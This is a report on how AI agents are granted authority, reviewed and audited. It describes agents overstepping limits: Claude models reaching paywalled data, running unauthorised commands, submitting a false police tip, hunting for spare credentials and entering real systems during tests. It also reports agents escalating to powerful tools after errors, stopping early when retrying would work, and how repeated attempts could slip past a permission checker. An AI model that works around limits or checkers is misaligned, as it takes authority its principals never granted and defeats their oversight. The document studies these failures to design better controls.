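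A person's attention does not grow with the number of requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues from computer modelling, without human participants, that asking a tiring reviewer more often can make an agent less safe. Anthropic's figures show how this could happen. Suppose that one of a hundred requests is dangerous, and that a reviewer would catch it 17% of the time in the first half of the session and 5% in the second, or 11% on average. Now suppose that a checker selects ten requests for review and includes the dangerous one 90% of the time. If the reviewer's rate stays at 17%, the reviewer would catch the dangerous request about 15% of the time (0.9 × 17%) while reviewing a tenth as many requests.

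Both rates are poor, and fewer prompts may not help as much as this assumes. Yan's participants spent about 12 seconds per decision when the model cut their prompts to ten, and eight seconds when they reviewed all 18. They still approved slightly more of the excess actions with ten prompts. But an 18-action session may be too short for fatigue to matter, and the ten remaining decisions may have been harder than average.

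Plans are easier for people to discuss than a series of commands, but people still don't always pay close attention to them. Felder and colleagues interviewed ten practitioners, and six said they skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or moved straight on. Some accepted plans they did not fully understand because they expected to check the code later. In the main study, developers made no comment or request in seven of the 32 sessions. Waypoint's users felt more ready to let the agent proceed, but they did not score significantly better on questions about the plan and the code.

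Approving a plan also doesn't limit what the agent can do. Felder and colleagues had agents carry out all 32 accepted plans, then checked whether they followed the requests developers had added during review. Agents followed 11 of 18 requests with the ordinary planning modes and 31 of 33 with Waypoint. One agent using an ordinary planning mode finished the server code but omitted the planned web and mobile changes, and its code still passed every test of the required behaviour. A plan can work as a grant only if something outside the model turns it into permissions, as MiniScope does with planned calls.

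People can also check the work at a few points along the way. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a model that chooses these points by weighing the time a check takes against the time lost when an early mistake spoils later steps. In a study where 48 people supervised agents and repaired their errors, 81% preferred the intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time. The model assumes that a person can correct a mistake and have the agent redo the work, so it suits a badly edited document much better than an email already sent to the wrong person.

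## Do tighter limits lead agents to work around them?

How much safety a narrow grant adds depends on what the agent does after an action is blocked. Suppose the GitHub assistant has a read-only token and the user asks it to fix the failing build. It finds the fault and tries to commit a fix to the repository, but GitHub rejects the change.

The assistant could respond in four ways:

- It could stop and report that its token doesn't allow writing.
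- It could ask the user for write access.
- It could find another permitted route, such as giving the user the corrected code in its reply.
- It could write the repair anyway, using a different credential that it finds on the user's machine.

Only the use of the other credential is a workaround. It is still a workaround if the repair is exactly what the user wanted, because the user never authorised the agent to use that credential.

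It can be hard to tell a permitted alternative from a workaround, because a refusal may concern the method or the result. Suppose a maintainer won't let the assistant delete the branch `fix-build`. Saving a copy first might be enough if the maintainer is only worried about losing the work, but not if a colleague is still using the branch. An agent that receives only an error code can't tell which reason applies.

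### Limits that Claude exceeded

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases from its tests and everyday work. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It reached data that the owners had restricted to people who had a token or had paid, went beyond the limits of its web-fetching tool, and ran commands on a server without authorisation. It also submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

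According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall, Anthropic Confirms* (2026), Anthropic's staff were using Claude for an ordinary statistics project when it obtained vote counts that the state of Georgia normally charges for. It did this without paying and without anyone asking it to. It did not access individual voter records or change any data.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on July 18 Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide through a Philadelphia police web form. Anthropic had set the model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The tip ended up as spam and no investigator received it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic: Claude Sent Philadelphia Police False Murder Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit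 anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. This was not a workaround, because nothing had blocked the action. A tighter limit that also ruled out submitting forms would have prevented the false tip.

In its March 2026 account of its permission checker, Anthropic attributes many dangerous actions to a more ordinary cause, which is agents being overeager to help. In one internal case, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task. Instead of asking, it looked for other credentials, which might have been meant for different work. In another, a check stopped a software release, and the agent tried to release the software without the check.

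Other cases are honest mistakes about what an action affects. An agent may think a shared resource is a test copy, or that a colleague's branch is its own. It isn't working around a limit, because it has seen no sign of one. Better judgement about refusals would not prevent this kind of error, but a credential that covers only the agent's own branch would.

An agent may also look for a workaround when nobody has refused it anything. In a case Anthropic described in August, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The checker blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do.

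These reports collect cases that somebody found, so they don't show how common workarounds are. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a third-party summary of one of Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports it publishes with new models), puts restriction circumvention at under 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is a single response from the model, and a long session can contain hundreds. If the true rate were just below 0.01% and the cases were spread evenly, about one in twenty sessions of 500 completions would contain a workaround. The monitoring also counts only the cases it detects.

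### An open route and a reason to look for it

A workaround requires that something blocks the agent, that another route to the goal is open, and that the agent takes it. The probability for a task is therefore

P(workaround) = P(blocked) × P(route open, if blocked) × P(route taken, if blocked and open)

Tighter limits give an agent more occasions to look for a workaround. Their effect on whether one is available depends on whether they remove authority or only one way of using it. Suppose the user limits the GitHub assistant to two reading tools but leaves the classic token in a file it can open. When the limit blocks an edit, the assistant has an occasion to look for another route, and the token provides that route. If the only credential within reach is a read-only token for one repository, GitHub refuses the edit and the assistant has no other authority to fall back on.

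Invented numbers can illustrate how much access to spare credentials matters. Suppose a broad grant blocks an agent in 2 of every 100 tasks and a narrow grant blocks it in 20, and that a blocked agent uses a spare credential one time in ten when one is within reach. If one is always within reach, the broad grant leads to 0.2 workarounds per 100 tasks and the narrow grant to 2. If the narrow grant leaves one within reach in only 1 of the 20 blocked tasks, it leads to 0.1 workarounds per 100 tasks, half the broad grant's 0.2.

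Anthropic's review of its test environments fits this account. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company searched transcripts of recent evaluations and found no case in which a model broke through its sandbox to reach forbidden outside resources. Models had used various human errors in configuring the sandboxes, though none of this compromised an outside system. The limits that the software enforced seem to have held, and the models used the access that the configuration errors left open. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that, after the October cases, Anthropic removed one route altogether by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

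Counting only workarounds would unfairly favour blanket mandates. An agent with the classic token that edits the wrong repository hasn't worked around anything, because nothing blocked the edit. In a test with few technical limits, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people and organisations.

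In four other incidents, Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them. In some cases they tried to stop the task. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to carry out a cyberattack. Still, the models had authority that nobody intended to give them, and being told they were in a simulation did not keep them from using it.

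### The causal claim is untested

The claim that tighter limits cause more workarounds is plausible but untested. No published experiment appears to have compared how often the same agents, given the same tasks, work around refusals under grants of different sizes. The limits in the October cases don't settle the question either. A website's fee, for instance, is set by an outsider and would apply however broad the user's grant was.

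The Portico experiments came fairly close to testing this, but they counted blocked proposals under two displays of the same rules, and the two sets of tasks gave opposite results. A proper test would need to vary the size of the grant separately from whether the agent can reach a spare credential. It would also need to record all four responses, because a grant that makes an agent stop more often causes different problems from one that makes it ask more often.

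### Stronger tools after a failure

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which a weaker tool fails and a stronger one is available. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), Yang, Bu and colleagues gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks, each with three standard tools and three with more privilege. Any of the six could complete the task alone. To change an employee's manager, for example, an agent could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database.

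The first call to a standard tool returned a temporary error that had nothing to do with permissions. The agent could then try again, switch to another standard tool, use a more powerful one or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a more powerful tool before trying every standard one. Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of the tasks. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

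These choices show that an obstacle can lead an agent to use more authority. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool first in only 5 tasks, but turned to one in 13 tasks after one standard tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. None of these choices was a workaround, because the principal had permitted every tool.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same tasks on eight models and measured the effect of failures more directly. Two small Qwen models used a powerful tool in 8% and 6% of tasks when every tool worked on the first call, and in 70% and 88% when each standard tool failed on its first call.

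The researchers also tested two remedies. They added a label to each tool that stated its privilege on a scale from 1 to 10, or told the agent to use the least privilege necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure. This table shows how often the five larger models used a powerful tool at any point:

| Model | No remedy | Labels | Instruction | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 87.3% | 76.5% | 69.1% | 57.0% |
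| Qwen3.5-397B | 77.2% | 73.0% | 53.5% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 62.9% | 71.3% | 67.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.0% | 9.7% | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% | 5.9% | 2.0% | 3.3% |

Labels alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. In one task, Qwen3.5 had to publish an article. Without a remedy, it tried one standard tool, received an error and switched to a powerful one. With labels alone, it tried each of the three standard tools once before switching. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first standard tool and succeeded.

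Claude Sonnet 4.6 typically tried each standard tool once, then stopped and reported the errors, often adding that it had deliberately avoided the powerful tools. This was safe, but the model completed only 19.9% of the tasks, even though a second attempt with any standard tool would have succeeded. Instructing it to retry raised the completion rate to 32.0%.

Agents might also respect refusals more than these results imply, because a temporary error suggests that the agent should try again or try something else, while a refusal means it lacks permission. The rates also depend on the set-up. Llama-3.1-8B made an over-privileged choice in 55.9% of tasks in Yang and colleagues' study and in 12.9% in Parkinson and colleagues' study. Both studies used models that were no longer the strongest available by late 2026.

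### Training agents to use less authority

Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't reliably make it choose weaker tools. Yang and colleagues applied an existing safety method to Qwen2.5-7B. Its score on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged tool choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. They then trained other models specifically to retry, to compare tools' privileges and to use powerful ones only as a last resort. For Qwen3-8B, this lowered the rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0% with little effect on its general abilities.

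In August 2026, Tu and Tu, in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on tasks that sometimes require considerable authority. They scored each action on six dimensions, such as changing data, reading secrets and making lasting changes. For each dimension, they compared the highest level the agent reached, z, with the level the task needed, z_req. The excess was

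Δ = max(z − z_req, 0)

An agent that must edit a file is therefore not penalised for writing to it, but an agent that only has to read the file is. The training also rewarded the model for handing a task to a person when that was the correct response. It penalised attempts that the environment blocked, so the model could not score well by probing a limit and relying on the software to stop it.

On 500 held-out tasks, each run several times, the share of runs that finished safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48% after training. The share of runs with actions that used excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. On the 200 held-out tasks of kinds the training had not covered, the original model tried to read forbidden material 52 times, and the trained model never did.

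These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, the models from the other two runs finished safely about 86% of the time, compared with nearly 98% for the best. The training also carried over poorly to Yang and colleagues' tasks, where the trained model made over-privileged choices 45.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% for the original. Training on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on that test, reduced the rate to 38.1%, and to 26.7% when the prompt also asked for least privilege. Tu and Tu conclude that such training complements permission gates and sandboxes but can't replace them. In terms of the formula for workarounds, training may make an agent less likely to take an open route, but it doesn't close the route.

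### What happens after a refusal

A well-designed refusal can make it easier for an agent to respond in permitted ways. Claude Code's permission checker gives a reason for each block, which helps the agent judge whether the objection is to its method or its goal. The reason comes with an instruction not to look for a way around the block. Similarly, an OAuth error that names the missing scope shows the agent exactly what to ask for. The agent also needs someone to ask, because if nobody will answer until morning, it can only stop or find another route.

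The alternative is to end the task at the first block. Anthropic does this in its tests when a model tries to escape its environment or unexpectedly obtains internet access: a classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. For ordinary coding, this would be very disruptive. Claude Code's checker wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless calls, so in a task with 250 calls, the chance of at least one false block is

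1 − 0.996²⁵⁰ ≈ 63%

if the errors are independent. Most long tasks would end for no good reason. When the agent can continue, a false block usually costs one more attempt.

Further attempts also give a persistent agent more chances. The checker missed 17% of overeager actions in Anthropic's test. If an agent ignored the instruction and kept trying such actions, and each attempt had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one of three attempts would succeed with probability

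1 − 0.83³ ≈ 43%

In practice, an agent's attempts at the same goal aren't independent, so a checker that catches one will often catch the next. But if the number of attempts is unlimited, even a checker with a low miss rate would eventually miss one.

Claude Code therefore hands over to a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. The first limit catches an agent that keeps pushing at one obstacle, and the second catches one that mixes blocked actions with permitted ones. If the agent runs without a user interface, the software ends the process instead. Anthropic has not published tests of other thresholds, so it's hard to say whether three and twenty are good choices. A legitimate task that needs an action the checker won't allow will also reach the limit, and the person then has to find out which kind of case it is. If handovers are frequent, users may widen the agent's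 grants, as many already do to avoid prompts.

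## What can be learned from a miss at each grain?

When a harmful action gets past every limit and reviewer, someone has to find out why, because each cause needs a different fix. For example, narrowing a token's permissions won't clarify a vague request, and clarifying the request won't correct a checker that approves whatever looks low-risk.

Suppose Alex asks an agent to clear out last spring's experiment files from a folder that the whole team shares. The agent deletes 100 files. Eight of them belonged to Alex's colleague Mina, who still needed them. The miss could have any of five causes:

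| Cause | How it could happen here | Evidence that would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The grant was too broad | The agent could delete everyone's files, but the task needed only Alex's | The terms of the grant, compared with the files the task needed |
| The request left out a limit | Alex meant "my files" but didn't write it | The full request and everything the agent read, with no rule about owners in either |
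| The checker or approver misjudged | The limit and the owner's name were both on the screen, and Alex approved anyway | A copy of what the approver saw |
| The agent disregarded a clear limit | Alex wrote "only my files", and the agent deleted Mina's after seeing her name on them | The agent's context just before the deletion |
| The approval did not match what ran | Alex approved deleting one file, and the command removed a folder | The approved call, the executed call and the files before and after |

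Several of these explanations can be true at once. The grant can always be blamed, since an agent can't delete a file outside its authority, but blaming it is useful only if someone could have written a narrower grant beforehand that still let the agent finish. This would be easy for the clean-up if the storage service records who owns each file, but much harder for the failing build.

Whether an agent disregarded a limit is harder to establish, because it depends on what the agent had read when it acted. An agent that deleted files by number without looking up their owners was careless, but it did not knowingly delete Mina's work. The agent's later explanation is weak evidence either way. A better test is to change one condition and rerun the agent or checker on the same case.

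### Limits that nobody wrote down

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran this kind of test on the permission checkers in Claude Code, Codex and a third coding agent, Qwen Code. Each agent worked through 128 tasks that involved cancelling jobs, restarting services, or deleting old files and branches. An answer key listed the objects that each task allowed the agent to change, and any action that affected something else counted as out of scope. (Another 244 cases with prompt injections served only to measure false blocks.)

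The agents proposed 143 out-of-scope actions. The checkers approved 13 of 24 in Claude Code (54%), 28 of 35 in Qwen Code (80%) and 78 of 84 in Codex (93%). They also blocked between 10% and 37% of the authorised actions. The checkers in Codex and Qwen Code blocked a slightly larger share of authorised actions than of out-of-scope ones, though differences this small could be due to chance.

To test whether poor judgement by the checkers explained the misses, the researchers resubmitted the recorded actions, without carrying them out, to a stronger checking model from the same company. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26. Claude Code's fell from 10 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the checker's second stage, and the product treats a refusal as a block. False blocks in the prompt injection cases rose from 23 to 134 of 224. More information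 about the targets didn't help overall either. When the researchers ran a common procedure with nine models, the miss rate was 58% with the usual information and 59% when the checker also received earlier tool outputs and details such as each object's owner.

The checkers lacked the rules. Of the 143 actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the request nor the tool outputs. In one case that closely resembles Alex's clean-up, a user asked an agent to delete stale experiment files without saying whose, and the answer key allowed it to delete only the user's own. A checker could see that a file belonged to someone else and still have no instruction protecting it.

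Yang and colleagues then added a scope statement to each request. One, for example, permitted deleting only files in the development environment that belonged to a user named alex and to one component of the software. The checkers judged all the recorded actions again:

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With scope statement | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With scope statement |
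|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

(The original miss rates differ from those above because a checker may answer differently when it sees the same action twice. Codex has a range because the researchers ran that comparison two times.)

The checkers missed fewer unauthorised actions and also blocked fewer authorised ones, which suggests that they had lacked information before. If they had only become stricter, they would have blocked more authorised actions. The fall in Codex's false blocks could be chance, however.

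The misses that remained are better evidence of faults in the checkers. A command to cancel a job may identify it only by number, while the owner's name appears in an earlier tool output that the Claude Code and Qwen Code checkers don't read. In the common procedure with scope statements, models missed 60% of out-of-scope cancellations without those outputs and 4% with them. The Codex checker had a different fault. It rates how well the request authorises an action and, separately, how risky the action is. In one run, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-scope actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, because the risk rating overrode the authorisation rating. For 15 of the 16, its written reasons mentioned that the action was small, contained or reversible.

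The scope statements also changed what the agents tried to do. When the three agents repeated the 128 tasks with the statements, none proposed an out-of-scope action in any of the 384 runs. In the original runs, 13 of Claude Code's tasks, 54 of Codex's and 24 of Qwen Code's ended with out-of-scope changes. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

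The researchers derived the statements from the answer key, so these results show what complete statements can achieve. Alex would have had to think of the owner, the environment and the component before the agent started, and forgetting one of them is the mistake at issue. The researchers did not test partial or mistaken statements, but they cite an experiment that clarified only the environment, in which agents still chose wrong targets in 40% to 49% of the runs that changed anything. The tasks also leave out limits on purpose, so 132 of 143 is not an estimate of how often missing limits cause misses in ordinary work.

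It is also debatable whether an unstated rule excuses the checker. A careful colleague would hesitate to delete someone else's files even if nobody had told them not to, and an organisation may reasonably expect the same of a checker. By that standard, many of the 132 actions involve both an incomplete request and a misjudgement.

### How agents fill the gaps

Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, varied only the wording of 69 operations tasks, producing 2,208 versions. They tested five combinations of agent and model with confirmation prompts turned off. In 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs where the agent acted, it changed the wrong object, went further than the task required, or both. They count these two errors separately, and doing the same could help an investigator. An agent often changes the wrong object because a phrase such as "the old one" fits several candidates,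 while it may go too far because of a command that is too sweeping, even though the target is correct.

Explicit limits also helped in *Overeager Coding Agents*, where Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code pairs of requests that were identical except that one stated the scope. Claude Code took out-of-scope actions in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% of runs without it. They warn that an agent given such a statement may match its actions against the text instead of working out what the user would want. Good behaviour under a detailed statement is therefore weak evidence that the agent would respect limits the statement omits.

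In one of the benchmark's clean-up tasks, a folder contained some rubbish and an old-looking file that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products deleted that file. Across the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% to 27.7% of runs, depending on which product ran it. The lowest rates came from a product that asks before continuing. An investigator who blames the model for a miss may therefore overlook the software around it.

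### One clean-up under three grains

Suppose Alex's request was only "Clear out last spring's experiment files". The evidence an investigator would have depends on how Alex's team had divided the agent's authority.

In March, an administrator gave the agent a blanket mandate, with a credential that can change or delete anything in the team's storage. The storage log shows that this credential deleted 100 files one afternoon in November. The investigator can see that the grant went far beyond what a clean-up needs and was approved months before anyone thought of this task. The grant doesn't refer to any request, so the investigator will find the missing limit only if someone kept the conversation. If the agent was using Alex's own credential, the log may not distinguish the agent's deletions from Alex's.

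With a session scope, Alex let the agent delete files in the experiments folder until the session ended. If the software stores the request, the grant and the deletions under one session number, the investigator can compare them directly. The request covers last spring's files and the grant covers the whole folder, but neither specifies whose files, which points to an omission in a particular decision that afternoon. The investigator can also check whether the agent deleted files from another season, which would be a separate fault.

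With per-action tickets, there are 100 records. Ticket 63 lists the agent, the file `run-417.csv`, the time and Alex's approval. The investigator can check it against the storage log to confirm that the agent deleted only the file Alex approved. The investigation then seems complete, because Alex approved the deletion of Mina's file.

### A hundred approvals and one decision

The approval screen may have shown only the file's name and folder, so Alex may never have known it was Mina's. At the pace of Yan's participants, Alex would have reached ticket 63 after more than eight minutes of nearly identical requests. Alex probably decided once that the clean-up should go ahead and then confirmed it a hundred times, but the tickets record a hundred separate decisions under Alex's name.

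The value of an approval as evidence depends on how often the same reviewer would have approved a bad action. Let f be the share of legitimate requests that the reviewer turns down and d the share of bad ones that the reviewer catches. The ratio

L = (1 − f) / (1 − d)

compares how often the reviewer approves legitimate and bad requests. If L is 1, an approval gives no information about whether the action was legitimate. People who saw a short description in Hossain and colleagues' study approved 91.7% of harmless requests and 55.0% of harmful ones, so L was about 1.7. When the prompt also stated the action's combined effect, L was about 3.5.

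For the three checkers that Yang and colleagues tested, L was between 0.87 and 0.98 in repeated judgements of the original requests, so an approval was no evidence that the action was authorised. With scope statements, L rose to between 3.7 and 4.9 for Codex and Qwen Code and to about 12 for Claude Code, although the last figure is based on only two misses.

Many weak approvals are not strong evidence when they share a flaw. If the screen never showed who owned each file, Alex approved all eight of Mina's files for the same reason, and asking him about a hundred more would not have helped. Blaming Alex would leave the flaw in place for the next user. Showing the owner on the screen, or limiting the grant to Alex's own files, would address it.

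### What an approval record has to contain

To tell a careless approver from an uninformed one, an investigator needs to know what the approver saw. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify which version of the work she approved, which policy applied, or which steps her approval covered. The paper's design stores each decision with a copy of the evidence the approver was shown, the version of the software that displayed it, the policy in force and a digest of the approved item. A separate program holds the only credential for the action and checks the record before it acts.

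The record also states whether each decision came from a person, an earlier decision that the software reused, or an automatic rule. Without this entry, an investigator could mistake ninety automatic approvals for human ones.

Bindschaedler and colleagues reconstructed such records from 271,035 traces of past code reviews, translations and writing suggestions. In the translation data, they used the records to trace extra disagreement with human decisions to a single rule that skipped review. The experiment shows that the records are feasible, but it doesn't show that they improve investigations, because it had no working approval system for comparison. The records also can't show what the reviewer saw elsewhere, such as a colleague's message.

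Current products provide much less. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) reports an audit of ten systems for running agents, none of which produces an approval record that a third party can verify. In four of the eight systems where this could be tested, the action that ran could differ from the one approved. An approval log from such a system can't by itself rule out the fifth cause. When 15 language models acted as approvers, they caught 98% of attacks if trusted code wrote the description of the action from the tool call, and 30% if it didn't. An approver's apparent poor judgement may therefore be a reasonable response to a misleading description.

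Checking that the executed call matches the approved one can miss a command's unexpected effects. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) proposes comparing the approved changes with the changes observed afterwards. For the clean-up, this means listing the files before and after and checking the differences against the files Alex approved.

Many organisations could not reconstruct a miss in this much detail. *AI agent permissions are outrunning security* (Zorz, 2026) reports on an October survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. In it, 84% claimed visibility into how AI systems access their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. Illumio sponsored the survey (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*). Other surveys give quite different figures. Radar Digital's *Only 17.5% can stop AI agents, survey says*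 (2026) cites a Salt Security survey that puts the share that fully track agents' actions at 12.5%. *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents’ actions* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline figure from a Palo Alto Networks report. The surveys asked different questions, and all three companies sell security products. The gap between 84% and 49% is more informative than any of the totals because both answers come from the same survey.

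### Horton: responsibility that travels with authority

Records become harder to interpret when agents delegate to one another. In the object-capability example, Bob reached the repository through Alice's forwarder, so the repository's log would show only Alice. *Delegating Responsibility in Digital Systems* (Miller, Donnelley and Karp, 2007) presents Horton, a protocol that attaches a responsible party to each delegated capability.

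Let Alice now be a coordinating agent, Bob a helper and Carol the storage service. Alice wants Bob to delete some old files:

1. Alice asks Carol to create access for Bob.
2. Carol creates a new capability for the same files and labels it with Bob's identity.
3. Carol seals it so that only Bob can open it, and Alice passes the sealed package to him.
4. Bob opens it through an exchange that only Carol could complete, which confirms that the capability came from her.
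5. Bob's requests now reach Carol through his own capability, and she logs them under his name. Bob logs Carol as the party responsible for the service he receives.

Without the seal, Alice could use Bob's capability herself and leave him with the blame. Without the exchange in the fourth step, she could give Bob a fake capability and make him blame Carol for bad service.

If Bob deletes Mina's files, Carol can switch off his capability and leave Alice's working. Miller and colleagues call this reactive control, as opposed to proactive control, which limits harm in advance. Reactive control works well only when the damage can be repaired. A wiki can let strangers edit its pages because they can't alter the page history, so someone can use it to restore whatever they damage. A storage service could move deleted files to a recovery folder that the agent can't empty.

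Horton doesn't force Alice to introduce Bob properly. She could let him use her own capability, but Carol would then hold her responsible for what he did. Before Carol shifts the blame to Bob, she needs some reason to believe that he is not just another name for Alice. This is a serious problem with AI agents, because a coordinator may be able to start fifty helpers with fifty new names. It seems safer to keep holding the coordinator, and whoever deployed it, responsible for all of them.

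Horton identifies who made a request but not what led to it. If Alex told Alice to spare Mina's files, but Alice left this out of Bob's instructions and Bob had them deleted, Carol's log would list the deletion under Bob. The investigator would need the messages between the agents to find Alice's omission.

### AuthorityLens: who could have caused the outcome

Before reading the logs, an investigator can work out which parties had the power to delete Mina's files. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) does this by finding the minimal groups that could bring about an outcome, meaning groups that would fail if any member were missing. In its example, a bank wants to compensate a client. If the case handler can pay directly, the case handler alone is such a group. If a payment reviewer must approve, the group is the case handler and the reviewer. If nobody has access to payments,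 there is no such group.

Under the blanket mandate, the agent could delete Mina's files by itself, but under tickets that the software enforces, it would need Alex. In either case, an administrator who can delete files directly could also delete them, so the logs would have to show whether the administrator or the agent did it.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to 599 possible outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project. When Codex asks the user for approval, its agent can cause 318 of them alone and another 279 together with the user. The average number of parties required is therefore

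(318 × 1 + 279 × 2) / 597 ≈ 1.47

In Codex's full access mode, the agent can cause all 599 outcomes alone, so the average number of parties needed is 1. Turning off approvals added only two possible outcomes, but it removed the second party from almost half of all outcomes.

A product's labels can mislead an investigator about which agents could have caused an outcome alone. OpenCode, another coding agent, has a planning mode that restricts ordinary file editing, but in that mode the agent could still cause the same 537 outcomes alone as in normal mode, by other permitted routes. Ruling it out because it was "only planning" would be a mistake. Extra agents don't necessarily add a check. A helper that Codex starts has the same authority as the agent that started it, so each helper is another agent that could have acted.

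The method measures what parties could do, so an investigator still needs logs to learn what they did. It also counts every required reviewer as a full participant, however carelessly that person approves. By this measure, the clean-up with a hundred tickets needed two parties, even if Alex approved mostly by reflex.

### Warnings before any harm

A refusal can reveal the same weakness as a miss without the damage. If Alex's grant had covered only Alex's files, the storage service would have refused eight deletions, and Alex could have seen that the request was unclear. Repeated refused attempts at one necessary step suggest an under-grant or a false block. Attempts to reach the same blocked goal by different routes suggest that the agent is disregarding the limit, and attempts at something unrelated to the task may point to a planted instruction. In the CapScope experiment, the harness stopped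 the planted action in 31 runs, and each of those blocks could have alerted someone. A blanket mandate blocks few actions, so it produces few such warnings.

Most refusals may still be false alarms. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, ten of them overeager, and a checker has the error rates Anthropic measured, blocking 0.4% of harmless calls and missing 17% of overeager ones. The checker would block about 40 harmless calls and eight overeager ones, so about five out of six refusals would be false alarms. Someone who reads every refusal could soon become as tired as someone who approves every action. Grouping refusals by goal or target would make the important ones easier to find.

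Approved actions can also show signs of a problem. A review could sensibly start with the 16 actions that Codex's checker approved despite rating them as poorly authorised, whether or not any of them caused harm.

Unused authority produces no refusals, so someone has to look for it by comparing what an agent can do with what its tasks require. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026), in *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, describe a team of three developers who had turned off approvals for their coding agents. Their development environments also held credentials that could reach production databases. Two of the agents deleted tables on production systems, but both were temporary tables that the developers had just created, and no production data was lost. Reviewers found the actions authorised and harmless. However, nothing in the controls would have distinguished a temporary table from a critical one.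 (The case is anonymised and comes from a security company, Bluebear Security, so it illustrates the problem without showing how common it is.)

Salomon and colleagues propose recording the excess authority itself, separately from the record of any one action. This record would list the agents and credentials involved, the effects they could have, the basis for judging what the tasks authorised, and the person responsible for the repair. Before the record is closed, someone has to test that the agents can no longer delete production tables without a separate check. A month without deletions would not be enough, because the same credentials could cause a different kind of damage in the next task.

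Their record also allows for uncertainty about what the principal wanted. The evidence can support the claim that a task authorised an effect, contradict it or leave it unknown. A person has to review unknown cases, such as Alex's request, which neither permitted nor forbade deleting Mina's files. If the only options were "authorised" and "unauthorised", the investigator would have to guess, and the record would not show that nobody had stated the limit.

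## Which grain suits which action?

Someone who finds that an agent has too much authority has to decide what to take away, and which of the remaining actions a person should approve before the agent takes them. The answer depends on how much time and effort a review takes and how much harm it is likely to prevent.

### When a review pays

Suppose an agent proposes an action. Let p be the probability that the action is harmful, L the loss if it goes ahead, and d the probability that a reviewer catches it. A review then prevents an expected loss of p × d × L. The review itself costs c, mostly in the reviewer's time. The reviewer may also turn down a harmless action, with probability f, and each of these false blocks costs b. Reviewing pays when

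p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × b

Assume that one action in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001), that a review costs $0.50, and that the reviewer never blocks a harmless action (f = 0). Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session. At that rate, reviewing pays when the loss is above

0.50 / (0.001 × 0.17) ≈ $2,900

Testers who had already answered 50 or more prompts caught about 5%, which raises the threshold to $10,000.

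Only the two detection rates come from measurements, and p is a guess. The $0.50 would pay for about 16 seconds of a reviewer's time at $110 an hour, roughly what Hossain and colleagues' volunteers needed with the simplest prompt. Setting f to zero favors review, since those volunteers also refused about 8% of harmless requests. If each such refusal costs $2 in delay, the threshold at 17% detection rises from $2,900 to about $3,900.

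*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a closely related rule for checking data that software has read from financial documents. If q is the probability that an entry is correct and r the probability that it is still wrong after a review, reviewing pays when

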